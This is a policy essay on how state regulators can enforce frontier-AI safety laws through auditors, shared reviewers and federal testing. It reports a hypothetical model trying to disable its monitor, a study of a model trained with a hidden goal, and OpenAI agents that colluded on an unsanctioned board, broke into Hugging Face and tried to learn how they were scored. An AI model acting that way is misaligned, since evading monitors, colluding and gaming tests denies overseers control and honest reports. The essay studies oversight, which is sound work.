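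The complaint lists eight lawyers under Attorney General Rob Bonta, the same number of people the governor had proposed for enforcing all of SB 53.

### What a company stands to lose

A company that cares only about money will disclose a problem honestly when

p × (F + R) > G

where *p* is the chance that the state catches a false or missing disclosure and proves it, *F* is the fine, *R* is everything else the company would lose, and *G* is what it gains by keeping quiet.

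The $1 million cap on the fine for a first violation is very small next to Anthropic's revenue. Fortune, reporting on a securities filing in November 2026, put that revenue at $17 billion for the third quarter, or about $128,000 a minute, so the cap equals about eight minutes of sales. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of SB 53 had a $10 million maximum, which would have equaled about 78 minutes.

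Suppose that Halden would lose $50 million by disclosing that its model had tried to switch off its monitor, because a large customer would delay a contract. If the chance of detection is 5% and the fine is the only cost, Halden's expected loss from silence is $50,000. Honesty pays only if the other losses exceed the following amounts:

- With a $1 million fine and a 5% chance of detection, $999 million.
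- With a $10 million fine and a 5% chance of detection, $990 million.
- With a $1 million fine and a 20% chance of detection, $249 million.

A tenfold increase in the fine barely changes the required losses, while a fourfold increase in the chance of detection cuts them by three quarters. Legislators who want to strengthen these laws would therefore do more by funding investigators than by raising the cap on fines, unless they raised it into the hundreds of millions.

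The other losses can be large. Customers may leave, investors may sue, and prosecutors may use other laws. California sued OpenAI under state unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and Boone reports that Bonta wants the court to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct. SB 53's cap does not limit either remedy. But customers and investors react only to what they hear about, so a company would avoid most of *R* if the state settled in private.

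The formula is crude. Some companies will report honestly because their staff think it right, and others will break a promise through carelessness. The chance of proof is also lower than the chance of discovery, because the false-statement rule exempts statements a company made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption will often cover a vague summary written by a lawyer.

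### Raising the chance of detection

An office with two employees can't make *p* large by itself, but it can benefit from other people who are looking. Suppose that the office's own reading has a 5% chance of exposing Halden's omission, an employee's report has a 10% chance, a comparison with another state's files has 5%, and outside researchers have 5%. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

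1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 23%

With a $1 million fine, the other losses then need to exceed only about $218 million. The percentages are invented, and the four checks are not independent, since a cautious company would hide the problem from everybody. Still, several weak checks can be much more effective than the office's own reader.

Publishing filings is the cheapest way for a small office to hold companies to them, because researchers, journalists and competitors can all read a framework and test a released model against it. These outsiders can't test models that only Halden's own staff use.

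For those models, employees are probably the best source. SB 53 protects workers who report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Breaking the act includes breaking the company's own framework, so an employee who knows that Halden skipped its evaluator doesn't have to judge whether a catastrophe is likely. If Halden fired the employee, and the employee showed that the report had contributed to the decision, Halden would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Definite commitments help too, because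 "the access list passed 100 on 2 March" is easier to report and to believe than a general worry about safety culture.

States can also check each other. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all rely on frameworks and incident reports. If Halden reports an incident to DIGIT on 3 March and Cal OES has heard nothing by 20 March, after California's deadline, somebody should ask why. Summaries of the same risk assessment filed in different states should also agree. The obstacle is sharing the files. California's act lets Cal OES and the attorney general send incident and employee reports to "appropriate state agencies", which may not include those of other states, and the clause does not mention the quarterly summaries. This is why Narayan's argument that New York could share its reports without new legislation matters.

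### Reading some filings closely

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) receives far more company reports than its staff can study. The staff review some in full and question others on a single topic, and they don't publish their criteria for choosing. They write to the company, asking it to explain a figure or add a missing disclosure, and the SEC later publishes the letters and replies. A review is not an approval, and companies can't predict which paragraph will draw a question, so the threat of one applies to every filing even though the staff read few closely.

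The SEC's selection of filings to review failed badly with Enron, the energy company that filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. SEC staff had not reviewed its annual reports for 1998, 1999 or 2000. A note in the 2000 report disclosed large transactions with partnerships that a senior Enron officer managed, and these partnerships turned out to be central to the fraud. A reviewer did not need to understand energy trading to ask who the officer was and why Enron was doing business with its own executive.

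Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the SEC to review every listed company's filings at least once every three years. The Act also lists factors for the SEC to consider when scheduling reviews, such as large corrections to past results, a volatile share price and importance to a sector of the economy.

Such a minimum is useful on a small register because random selection alone could miss a company for years. If DIGIT had eight companies and gave each a one in two chance of close review every year, a given company would have a one in eight chance of going three years without one. On average, one of the eight would do so, and it might be the company that most needed review. With so few companies, DIGIT could review each of them closely every year and add a surprise review or two. It can read all the documents anyway, so it needs to ration only the slow work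 of asking for records, comparing dates and following up the answers.

The SEC has stronger tools than DIGIT, including the power to demand records and to sue. But DIGIT could still publish its questions about the public frameworks, along with the replies, as the SEC does. Customers would expect an explanation from a company that left a simple question unanswered on a state website.

### Objections

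Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step for transparency but objects that companies choose their own standards. The act doesn't stop a company from publishing a framework that says, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. A company can also drop a promise by publishing a new version. Lawmakers knew the bill set no standards, since a California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version noted that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' plans.

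Companies must publish and explain material changes to their frameworks, so anyone can compare the versions, and a change does not excuse an earlier breach. Few large companies would want to publish a framework that promises nothing while their rivals promise a lot. But if the whole industry weakens its frameworks together, comparison with rivals no longer creates that pressure. Even a company that follows its framework perfectly and finds a serious risk has no separate duty under the act to reduce it.

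California's governor now appears to accept the objection. His *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations that the state, instead of the companies, should set baseline standards, and that companies should undergo independent testing throughout training, development and release. A baseline of definite requirements, like the 100-employee limit, would suit a small office, but the state would have to find someone else to do the independent testing.

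A second difficulty is that the quarterly summaries are confidential, so researchers and journalists can't check them and *p* falls. But secrecy also lowers *G*. If Halden tells DIGIT in confidence that its model twice tried to switch off its monitor, no customer finds out and no official can order it to stop using the model. Halden's main worry is that the attorney general may one day use the admission in court. Confidential filing could therefore produce franker reports than publication would, provided that the office uses them. If companies learn that nobody reads the summaries, they may stop putting effort into them.

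SB 53 gives whistleblowers limited protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The act's own protections apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes contractors and most engineers. The act preserves California's general whistleblower law, so an engineer on another team can still report that Halden broke SB 53 or its own framework. That engineer is in a much weaker position when the company is doing something dangerous that no law forbids, and SB 53 forbids rather little. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the act did not cover the OpenAI break-in.

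Companies can also resist investigators. Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with published material and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI told Boone that it has engaged constructively with the office. If the allegation is right, eight lawyers with subpoena power could not get the full record before they sued, even though the event was public and the victim cooperated. Halden's missing evaluator would be a smaller matter with no victim to complain, and the state would need records that only Halden holds. The next question is whether someone with a contractual or legal right to be inside the company could get those records more easily.

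## The view that licensed outside auditors should do the technical checking

Auditors can get access that officials often can't. A bank opens its ledgers to its accountants because it hired them and because the law requires audited accounts. Lawmakers in several states now want a similar arrangement for AI. A private firm with its own engineers would count the trials on Halden's servers and judge whether 400 are enough to prove anything, and the state would supervise the firm.

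Outside auditors could give small regulators the technical expertise they lack. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), a staff analysis of a California bill, cites the state's limited resources and expertise as a reason to ensure that qualified independent auditors exist. Private firms can pay engineers more than state salary scales allow. A firm that audits several developers also learns how each one tests its models, which no developer knows about its rivals.

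### Regulatory markets

The fullest version of the idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies legal systems for AI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that legislatures don't know enough to turn public demands into technical rules, and that companies left to regulate themselves don't answer to voters. They propose requiring companies to buy regulation from government-licensed private firms.

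Driverless cars are a good example of how this could work. The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum number of serious crashes per million miles. Private firms would work out how to achieve it and apply for licenses. Every carmaker would have to hire one of the licensed firms but could choose which. The firm would set rules for its clients and inspect them. The government would compare the firms by their clients' crash rates and revoke the license of any firm whose clients' cars crash too often.

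Competition should push the private regulators to find cheaper and better ways of preventing crashes, but it could also push them to be lenient, because a carmaker may prefer the firm that asks the fewest questions. The threat of losing the license has to outweigh the temptation to be lenient, so the government must be able to tell a lenient firm from a strict one.

A state can use crash rates to judge auditors of car safety by results, but frontier AI has no comparable measure. Suppose a lenient auditor has four clients, each with a 1 in 500 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. There would still be about an 85% chance that none of them caused one in twenty years (0.998^80 ≈ 0.85). Since the state can't wait for results, it has to judge auditors by their methods, which takes some of the expertise it hoped to do without.

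### California's two acts

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 changed so much in the legislature that many descriptions of it are out of date. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the successive versions. Under an early version, which followed Hadfield and Clark fairly closely, the attorney general would have designated private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that fell short. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Edelman found that judges came to treat compliance procedures as evidence of good conduct, and this version would have written that practice into statute.

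By June 2026 the bill instead created a seven-member commission to write safety standards, and on 24 August legislators removed that too. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reprints, gives the work to the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which oversees the state's own administration. It creates independent verification organizations (IVOs), private auditors that GovOps has recognized as having expertise in assessing AI risks. The process should run as follows:

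1. By 1 January 2028, GovOps publishes criteria for becoming an IVO, after consulting working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.
2. An auditor applies, describing its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use.
3. GovOps considers whether the applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical staff and is independent of the companies it will assess.
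4. Companies that want an assessment hire the IVO and pay it at market rates. The payment can't depend on the result.
5. The IVO reports every year to GovOps and the legislature on its methods and on any relevant changes to its governance or funding.
6. GovOps can suspend or end the designation, for example over a misrepresentation, a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity.

Step 4 is optional. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes his bill as a voluntary framework, and the act expressly lets companies build and sell AI without hiring an IVO.

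AB 1405 is compulsory, but only for auditors. From 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with GovOps. A covered audit is one of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an audit of how Halden follows its framework would probably count. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists what an auditor must submit: contact details, the laws it audits under, any certifications, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. GovOps does not have to judge whether the procedure is any good, and the act gives it no express ground for turning an applicant down, so registration is in effect a completeness check.

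The rules on conduct are stricter. An auditor may not review its own work or take a client whose relationship with it would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It may not assign anyone who, in the past year, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. People working on an audit can't look for a job with the client until they finish. The 2025 version would have made them wait twelve months, which the Senate Judiciary Committee described as a way to prevent collusion. GovOps could restore the wait, because the act lets the agency add its own independence standards.

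Suppose Halden hires an IVO in 2029, and the IVO discovers the 200 missing trials. The IVO must give Halden a signed report with the results, any gaps in the access it had and, where appropriate, suggested remedies. Neither act requires anyone to send that report to GovOps, Cal OES or the attorney general. The IVO's annual report to the state covers its methods and funding, but not its findings at Halden.

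Halden could shelve the report, but it would run a legal risk, because it could hardly rely on SB 53's good-faith exemption after reading that there were 600 trials, not 400. The auditor must keep its evidence for ten years, so the attorney general could examine it later. But the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect something.

### Illinois's annual audits

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require such audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, every large frontier developer must hire an independent third-party auditor each year from 1 January 2028. The auditor checks compliance with the act's main section, which covers the developer's framework, transparency reports, quarterly summaries and statements about catastrophic risk.

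The act gives the auditor a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of everything Halden has published. An Illinois auditor could compare the list of people with access against the date of the outside evaluator's report, which no official in California or New York can do without a lawsuit or Halden's cooperation. Halden can set security conditions, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises and take no notes.

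The auditor then writes a report on whether Halden has "substantially complied", with an explanation of any material deviations and a detailed assessment of internal controls. Within 30 days Halden must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Halden makes the redactions, and the act gives the agency no right to see what lies underneath. (The act does exempt unredacted reports "in the possession of" the state from public-records requests, so its drafters must have expected a few to turn up.)

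This is a consistency check with access to the files. If Halden's framework promises 400 trials and Halden ran 400, it has complied, even though 400 are too few to support its conclusion. Anthropic has proposed a more demanding review. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of the earlier bill, quotes the company's plan for evaluators to publish their own reviews of a developer's risk report. They would say whether the analysis was rigorous, whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they disagreed with the stated level of risk. An office that couldn't make this substantive assessment itself could still read the published review.

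The penalty for skipping an audit in Illinois may be smaller than the price of a good audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can seek it. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, so they are unlikely to refuse an audit outright, but they might be tempted to buy a cheap one.

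### Audits that New York and Washington may add

New York and California both considered compulsory audits in 2025 and dropped them. According to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, New York's original RAISE Act would have required developers to hire auditors and report each year to the attorney general, but concerns about cost and effectiveness helped defeat the requirement. An early version of California's SB 53 included a similar one.

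The idea has now returned in both states. A New York proposal called "RAISE Act 2.0" would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). It would also give regulators more authority to scrutinize how companies develop models, and might limit the computing power they use. In California, Newsom has ordered agencies to fast-track SB 813 and AB 1405, and the November 2026 recommendations, on which Hadfield advised, would make independent verification mandatory. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

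Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had also promised the federal government that they would hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors a month before those standards exist. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't give the state offices a right to the auditors' reports, although DIGIT could try to require them by regulation.

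### What the state still has to know

Delegating the technical work to auditors won't greatly reduce the number of organizations a state has to watch. If there are five to eight large developers, perhaps three or four auditors will serve them. The state still needs to decide what the auditors should look for, choose competent ones, notice when one becomes too lenient, and act on what they find. It must also be willing to suspend an auditor even when only two others could take over its clients.

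Industry groups doubt that a small body can do this. The California Chamber of Commerce, quoted by the Assembly committee, objected to the seven-member commission because AI is used in medicine, finance, transport and many other fields. It wrote that "no seven individuals can reasonably be expected to possess the collective expertise" to judge standards and auditing methods in all of them. The Chamber contrasted the commission with established standards bodies, which bring together thousands of specialists over many years.

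The Chamber's objection holds for AI as a whole. Someone who can judge tests of software that reads X-rays may know nothing about tests of whether a model will help build a weapon. When the legislature abolished the commission, it moved this problem to GovOps without solving it, because SB 813 still covers every kind of AI. The working groups should help, although they will include engineers from the companies that IVOs will assess. The objection is much weaker for a body that licenses only auditors of frontier models, since it would need only a few specialists in a few subjects. A standard that takes years to write also could not keep up with how often frontier companies release new models.

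The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, made a more precise complaint in a letter to McNerney the day after the commission disappeared. It pointed out that SB 813 does not require an IVO to have any minimum experience, a record of similar work, recognized accreditation or independently validated methods. GovOps will have to decide how much of each to require. The group opposes any state scheme, but its list would be a good start for the criteria GovOps has to publish.

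A small regulator can test auditors without being able to do their job. It could give each applicant a model with a planted flaw and see who finds it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran this kind of test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the goal. Three teams found it. The fourth did not. It had no access to the model's weights or training data and could only use the model as an ordinary customer would. Experts would have to build such a test, but staff without technical training could grade it. The result also suggests that licensing auditors would do little good unless they have deep access to the model.

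The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives GovOps's estimate that a register of auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, roughly two to three and a half times what the governor requested for receiving SB 53 filings and enforcing the act combined. The estimate is for an earlier version of the bill, and GovOps may cover its costs with fees. But if twenty firms registered, covering even the lower figure would require a yearly fee of $250,000 from each, which would discourage the small nonprofits that have done much of the independent testing so far.

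### When companies pay their checkers

In California and Illinois, companies choose and pay the auditors who check them. Supporters of this arrangement say that financial auditing works the same way and that auditors have reputations to protect. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that signed off on Enron's books and collapsed as a result. But the risk to its reputation didn't stop Andersen from signing those accounts. Congress evidently didn't think reputation was enough, since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a board that inspects the largest audit firms every year and others that audit listed companies at least once every three years.

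Both states forbid companies from tying an auditor's fee to the result, but this removes only the most direct kind of pressure. Suppose Halden pays its auditor $2 million a year and would normally keep it for ten years. If an honest but harsh report makes Halden 30 percentage points more likely to switch auditors, writing it costs the auditor about $6 million in expected fees (30% of $20 million), even though the fee for that report stays the same.

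European makers of medical devices hire the notified bodies that certify their products, and Facebook hired the assessors who checked its privacy practices for a federal regulator, but the cleanest evidence on paid checkers comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant picked and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants and put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

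- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could no longer shop around.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers went back to re-measure about a fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the re-measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings, and the dirtiest plants cut it the most.

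The experiment can't show how much each remedy contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Its audits were also easier to check than AI audits, because smoke has a legal limit and a second engineer can measure the same chimney a few days later. Under the act, an auditor judges whether Halden "substantially" complied, so one who wants to please Halden can give a lenient opinion without inventing a number. Re-checking would work for the countable parts of an AI audit, such as how many trials Halden ran, but much less well for the auditor's opinion of them.

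METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has already done the kind of investigation that AI auditors might do. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR investigated how they had behaved, reasoned and worked together, and published the results in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test, rather than to steal the answers.

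Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but it could not have learned any of this from its own servers, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records of the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access and, if the state's complaint is right, METR got more that way than California's lawyers did with subpoenas.

But METR depended on OpenAI for more than access. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 of model credits, which OpenAI provided free, and that METR ran it on a model from the same family as the agents in the attack. Nothing suggests that the free credits softened the findings, which were embarrassing for OpenAI. Still, METR would need similar help for its next inquiry, and a model may miss the same problems in related models that it would miss in itself. Few state offices could have paid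 for the credits, which were worth about two-thirds of the yearly sum that California's governor requested for Cal OES to handle every filing under SB 53.

The new laws adopt very little of what worked in Gujarat:

| | Gujarat experiment | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Who picks the auditor? | Researchers, at random | The company | The company |
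| Who pays? | A central pool, at a fixed fee | The company | The company |
| Who re-checks the auditor's work? | Independent engineers, on a random sample | GovOps may investigate after a complaint | Nobody |
| Is there a bonus for accuracy? | Yes, in the second year | No | No |
| Who must receive the full findings? | The regulator | The company | The company; the state gets a redacted copy |

Some companies would accept greater auditor independence. Anthropic's plan, for example, calls for government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer. Assigning auditors at random would meet more resistance, because Halden wouldn't want an auditor who had spent the previous month in a rival's offices. Illinois's rules on notes and copying should reassure Halden, but they would also make it harder for a second auditor to check the work, because the first wouldn't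 have been allowed to write anything down.

New York has the beginnings of a central pool for audit fees, because the Department of Financial Services can already charge large developers for the cost of running the RAISE Act. A new law could let DIGIT add audit fees to that charge, choose the auditors by lottery and pay another firm to repeat a tenth of the tests. A compliance lawyer could run the lottery and send the invoices. DIGIT would need its own expert mainly when the two firms disagreed.

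## The view that review belongs in a shared or national body

If DIGIT needed an expert only when two audit firms disagreed, that expert would have little to do for most of the year. California and Illinois would each want one too, and all three states would be hiring from the same small pool. Some people therefore think states should keep their powers but share their reviewers. Others, including the White House and OpenAI, want states to leave frontier AI to the federal government. Both groups accept that a small office lacks expertise, but they disagree about who should decide. A DIGIT official would still decide what to do about Halden if states shared reviewers, but might have no say if the federal government took over.

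### How insurance departments share reviewers

American states have been sharing reviewers for insurance pricing since 2019. Insurers file their rates with the insurance department of each state where they sell policies, and they increasingly set those rates with statistical models that predict how much a customer will claim. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) is a nonprofit whose members are the chief insurance regulators of the fifty states, Washington, D.C. and five territories. In a white paper, the NAIC (2020) acknowledged that these techniques were changing quickly and left many state regulators without the tools to review them. By then it had a contract for states to sign, a review method developed with a consulting actuary, and a confidential database of finished reviews.

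The NAIC (2025) set out the procedure in a draft manual:

1. An insurer files a pricing model with a state, along with supporting documents.
2. A state official searches the database to see whether anyone has already reviewed the model.
3. If not, the official collects any missing documents, using a checklist for that type of model, and asks the NAIC for a review. NAIC staff reply within two business days with a completion date, and the official can take it or withdraw the request.
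4. The staff write a technical report on the model.
5. The official decides which objections to send to the insurer. The staff hold two more slots open to assess the replies, and aim to finish within 30 days of receiving them.
6. If important questions remain, the official arranges a call with the insurer.
7. The state decides whether the filing complies with its own law.

The report goes into the database, where officials in every participating state can read it. NAIC staff have no regulatory authority. The state, rather than NAIC staff, writes the objections, recommends accepting or rejecting a model, and tests whether it has an unlawful effect on a particular group.

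The checklists show how an expert can help generalists. For the most common type of model, the insurer must explain why each variable would plausibly affect risk, disclose known errors in its data, and promise to keep the dataset for at least seven years. If something looks unusual, the staff may also want a list of variables the insurer considered and dropped. The AI equivalent would be a list of the trials Halden ran and left out of its summary.

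It is hard to tell how widely states use the service. The NAIC does not distribute the list of states that have signed, and its manual gives no count of finished reviews. Maine is known to have signed because a trade group has commented on its agreement. But signing is weak evidence of use, because some states sign only in case their own modeling expert resigns. The scheduling rules give a rough idea of the scale. Staff keep at least four slots a month open for states with short legal deadlines, or at least 48 a year. A state can normally request no more than two initial reviews a month. Staff concentrate on the twenty largest insurance groups and on vendors that operate in at least ten states.

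The arrangement costs the states very little. In its 2026 budget, the NAIC (2025) expects $175.2 million in operating revenue, including $2.6 million in members' dues, an average of about $46,000 per member. The industry pays most of the rest through filing fees and service charges. States pay nothing extra for a model review.

The NAIC is also trying out a common set of questions about AI. The questions cover how an insurer uses and governs AI across the company, whereas each of the NAIC's model reviews covers a single pricing model. Twelve states began piloting the tool in March 2026, and the NAIC (2026) now calls it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Examiners start with general questions and can move to more detailed sets if the answers worry them. According to a June record from the NAIC (2026), the pilot states have used the tool in financial examinations, checks on how insurers treat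 customers, and more general inquiries. The states also compare what they learn.

The pilot was due to run through September. Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) reported that a revised version would then go out for public comment. According to NCOIL's *Atlanta Dialogue Minutes* (2026), Oklahoma's insurance commissioner, Glen Mulready, told state legislators that the tool was optional for regulators.

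### A pool for AI filings

States could copy much of this for frontier AI. If an expert needs two weeks to assess one quarterly summary, eight developers sending 32 summaries a year would create 64 weeks of work. The work also needs at least three specialists: a biologist, a security engineer and someone who has tested models for behavior such as disabling a monitor. If California, New York and Illinois each hired all three, they would employ nine people, each with about five months of reading a year, to review largely the same risk assessments that a shared team of three could handle.

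The pool's report on Halden's summary might just list the questions an expert would ask about the 400 trials. DIGIT's compliance lawyer could send Halden these questions without having the expertise to come up with them.

Getting answers from Halden would be harder than getting them from an insurer. An insurer that wants to charge new rates has a strong reason to reply, and the NAIC tells states to insist on complete documents before they request a review. Halden needs nobody's approval, so a pool would help the states ask better questions but would not require Halden to answer them. Requiring answers would take a new law or, in New York, a regulation.

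The reviewers would also need access to the filings. Narayan proposes that New York share its confidential reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulation. This suits DIGIT, which is part of the Department of Financial Services, and would save each state from building its own secure system for a few dozen short documents a year.

A platform doesn't determine what each state may put on it, though. The NAIC's contract has to cite the state law that allows the department to share confidential files, and a state that receives a file must keep it confidential. In comments published with the NAIC's *2026 Proposed Charges* (2025), the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a trade group, praised Maine's agreement. But it attributed the agreement's strength mainly to Maine's statutes and warned that some other states protect companies less well.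 The secrecy of Halden's summary would likewise depend on the weakest records law among the states that received it. New York would also have to fix the drafting error in its own exemption before asking other states to trust it. California would have to widen its sharing clause, or the quarterly summaries would be shared in only one direction.

The European Union has a pool of this kind, a scientific panel of about 60 independent experts that the European Commission appointed in June 2026 under the EU's AI Act. National authorities, many of them short of technical staff, can ask panel members for help with enforcement and may have to pay a fee. The panel can also alert the Commission's AI Office if it thinks a general-purpose model poses a serious risk across the EU.

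The EU's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models across the union, while national authorities handle most other AI systems and can borrow experts from a pool of sixty. That is only about two experts for each of the 27 countries, and the AI Office uses the pool too. But a small authority with one difficult case a year may need a specialist for only two weeks.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposed in 2022 that regulators of different industries should share a hub of AI expertise. An American state could set up such a hub within its own government, which would avoid sending confidential files across state lines. In California, for instance, a single team could advise Cal OES on frontier models and the Office of Suicide Prevention on companion chatbots. A state team would be better at reviewing filings about chatbots and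 hiring tools than about biological weapons, because few states employ anyone who could judge the latter.

### The case for one national regulator

The best argument for a national regulator is that it would have information no state can get. To judge whether a model gives real help with a pathogen, a reviewer has to know which steps are difficult and which are already public, and governments keep some of that secret. OpenAI made this point in its 2 June 2026 proposal for a federal framework, noting that the federal government has classified intelligence, specialists in biological and nuclear defense, and secure computers for running tests. A national regulator could also hire one strong team instead of leaving fifty states to compete for people, and its authority would better match the risk, since a catastrophe that began in California would spread to other states.

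The White House argues that a company answering to many legislatures spends money on compliance that it could spend on research, while the country is racing China. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, traces how the administration has acted on this argument. In July 2025 its AI Action Plan recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal funds. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override state laws (preemption).

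The complaint about a patchwork is fair for AI law as a whole, because states have introduced hundreds of bills on all sorts of subjects, but it is much weaker for the laws on frontier models. CSIS compared nine frontier frameworks, including six state bills, and found that all of them require companies to write a safety framework, assess risks, reduce them and publish something about it. A developer that already complies in California mainly has to file a registration form and report incidents sooner to comply in New York. Illinois's annual audit is a real extra cost. The White House's argument will get stronger if more states add requirements of that size that differ from one another.

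An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress, which can, dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation in 2025. State regulators have continued their work on AI. After the December order, Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, defended that work as consistent with federal law, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. He said that blocking it would depart from a system of state regulation that had worked for more than 150 years.

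### CAISI and the deadline problem

The obvious candidate for a national reviewer is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. According to CSIS, CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. So it already does independent testing, which Cal OES and DIGIT have no power to do. But these agreements are voluntary, and so is the framework for early government access to models that a June 2026 executive order set up.

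OpenAI's proposal would make the evaluations compulsory for the most capable models once CAISI had the staff and equipment to do them. CAISI would test a model before public release and recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that the requirement would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest.

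Suppose five developers each submit eight models a year to CAISI, 40 in total. If each CAISI team needs four weeks per model and can finish twelve a year, three teams can finish 36. At least four models, or 10%, would be released without a finished evaluation. If submissions rose to 60 and CAISI hired no more staff, at least 24 models, or 40%, would be released without one.

These are best cases because they assume evenly spaced submissions. If seven models arrived in one week and the deadline was 30 days, the three teams would finish three evaluations and the other four models would be released untested. A developer that expected a bad result could time its submission for a rush. CAISI might also meet every deadline by testing less, since a four-week evaluation squeezed into one week would still count as complete.

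Khan suggests either funding CAISI in line with its workload or replacing automatic permission with a limited extension. In the example, another 30 days would let the teams finish three more of the seven models, leaving one. Khan estimates that a draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. That is more than 160 times what California's governor requested for Cal OES to receive filings under SB 53. Khan still thinks the deadline would be hard to meet on that budget, because experts and classified computing facilities are expensive.

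A test before public release also misses models that stay inside the company, like most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI proposes periodic technical assessments that would cover internal use. CAISI would certify private assessors to carry them out and would receive their findings, making it a national version of the agency that designates IVOs in California. Khan doubts that private assessors are necessary. They make sense when there are too many assessments for the government to handle, but about five companies are at the frontier, and CAISI could assess them itself. That would avoid the problem of assessors who want to please the companies that pay them.

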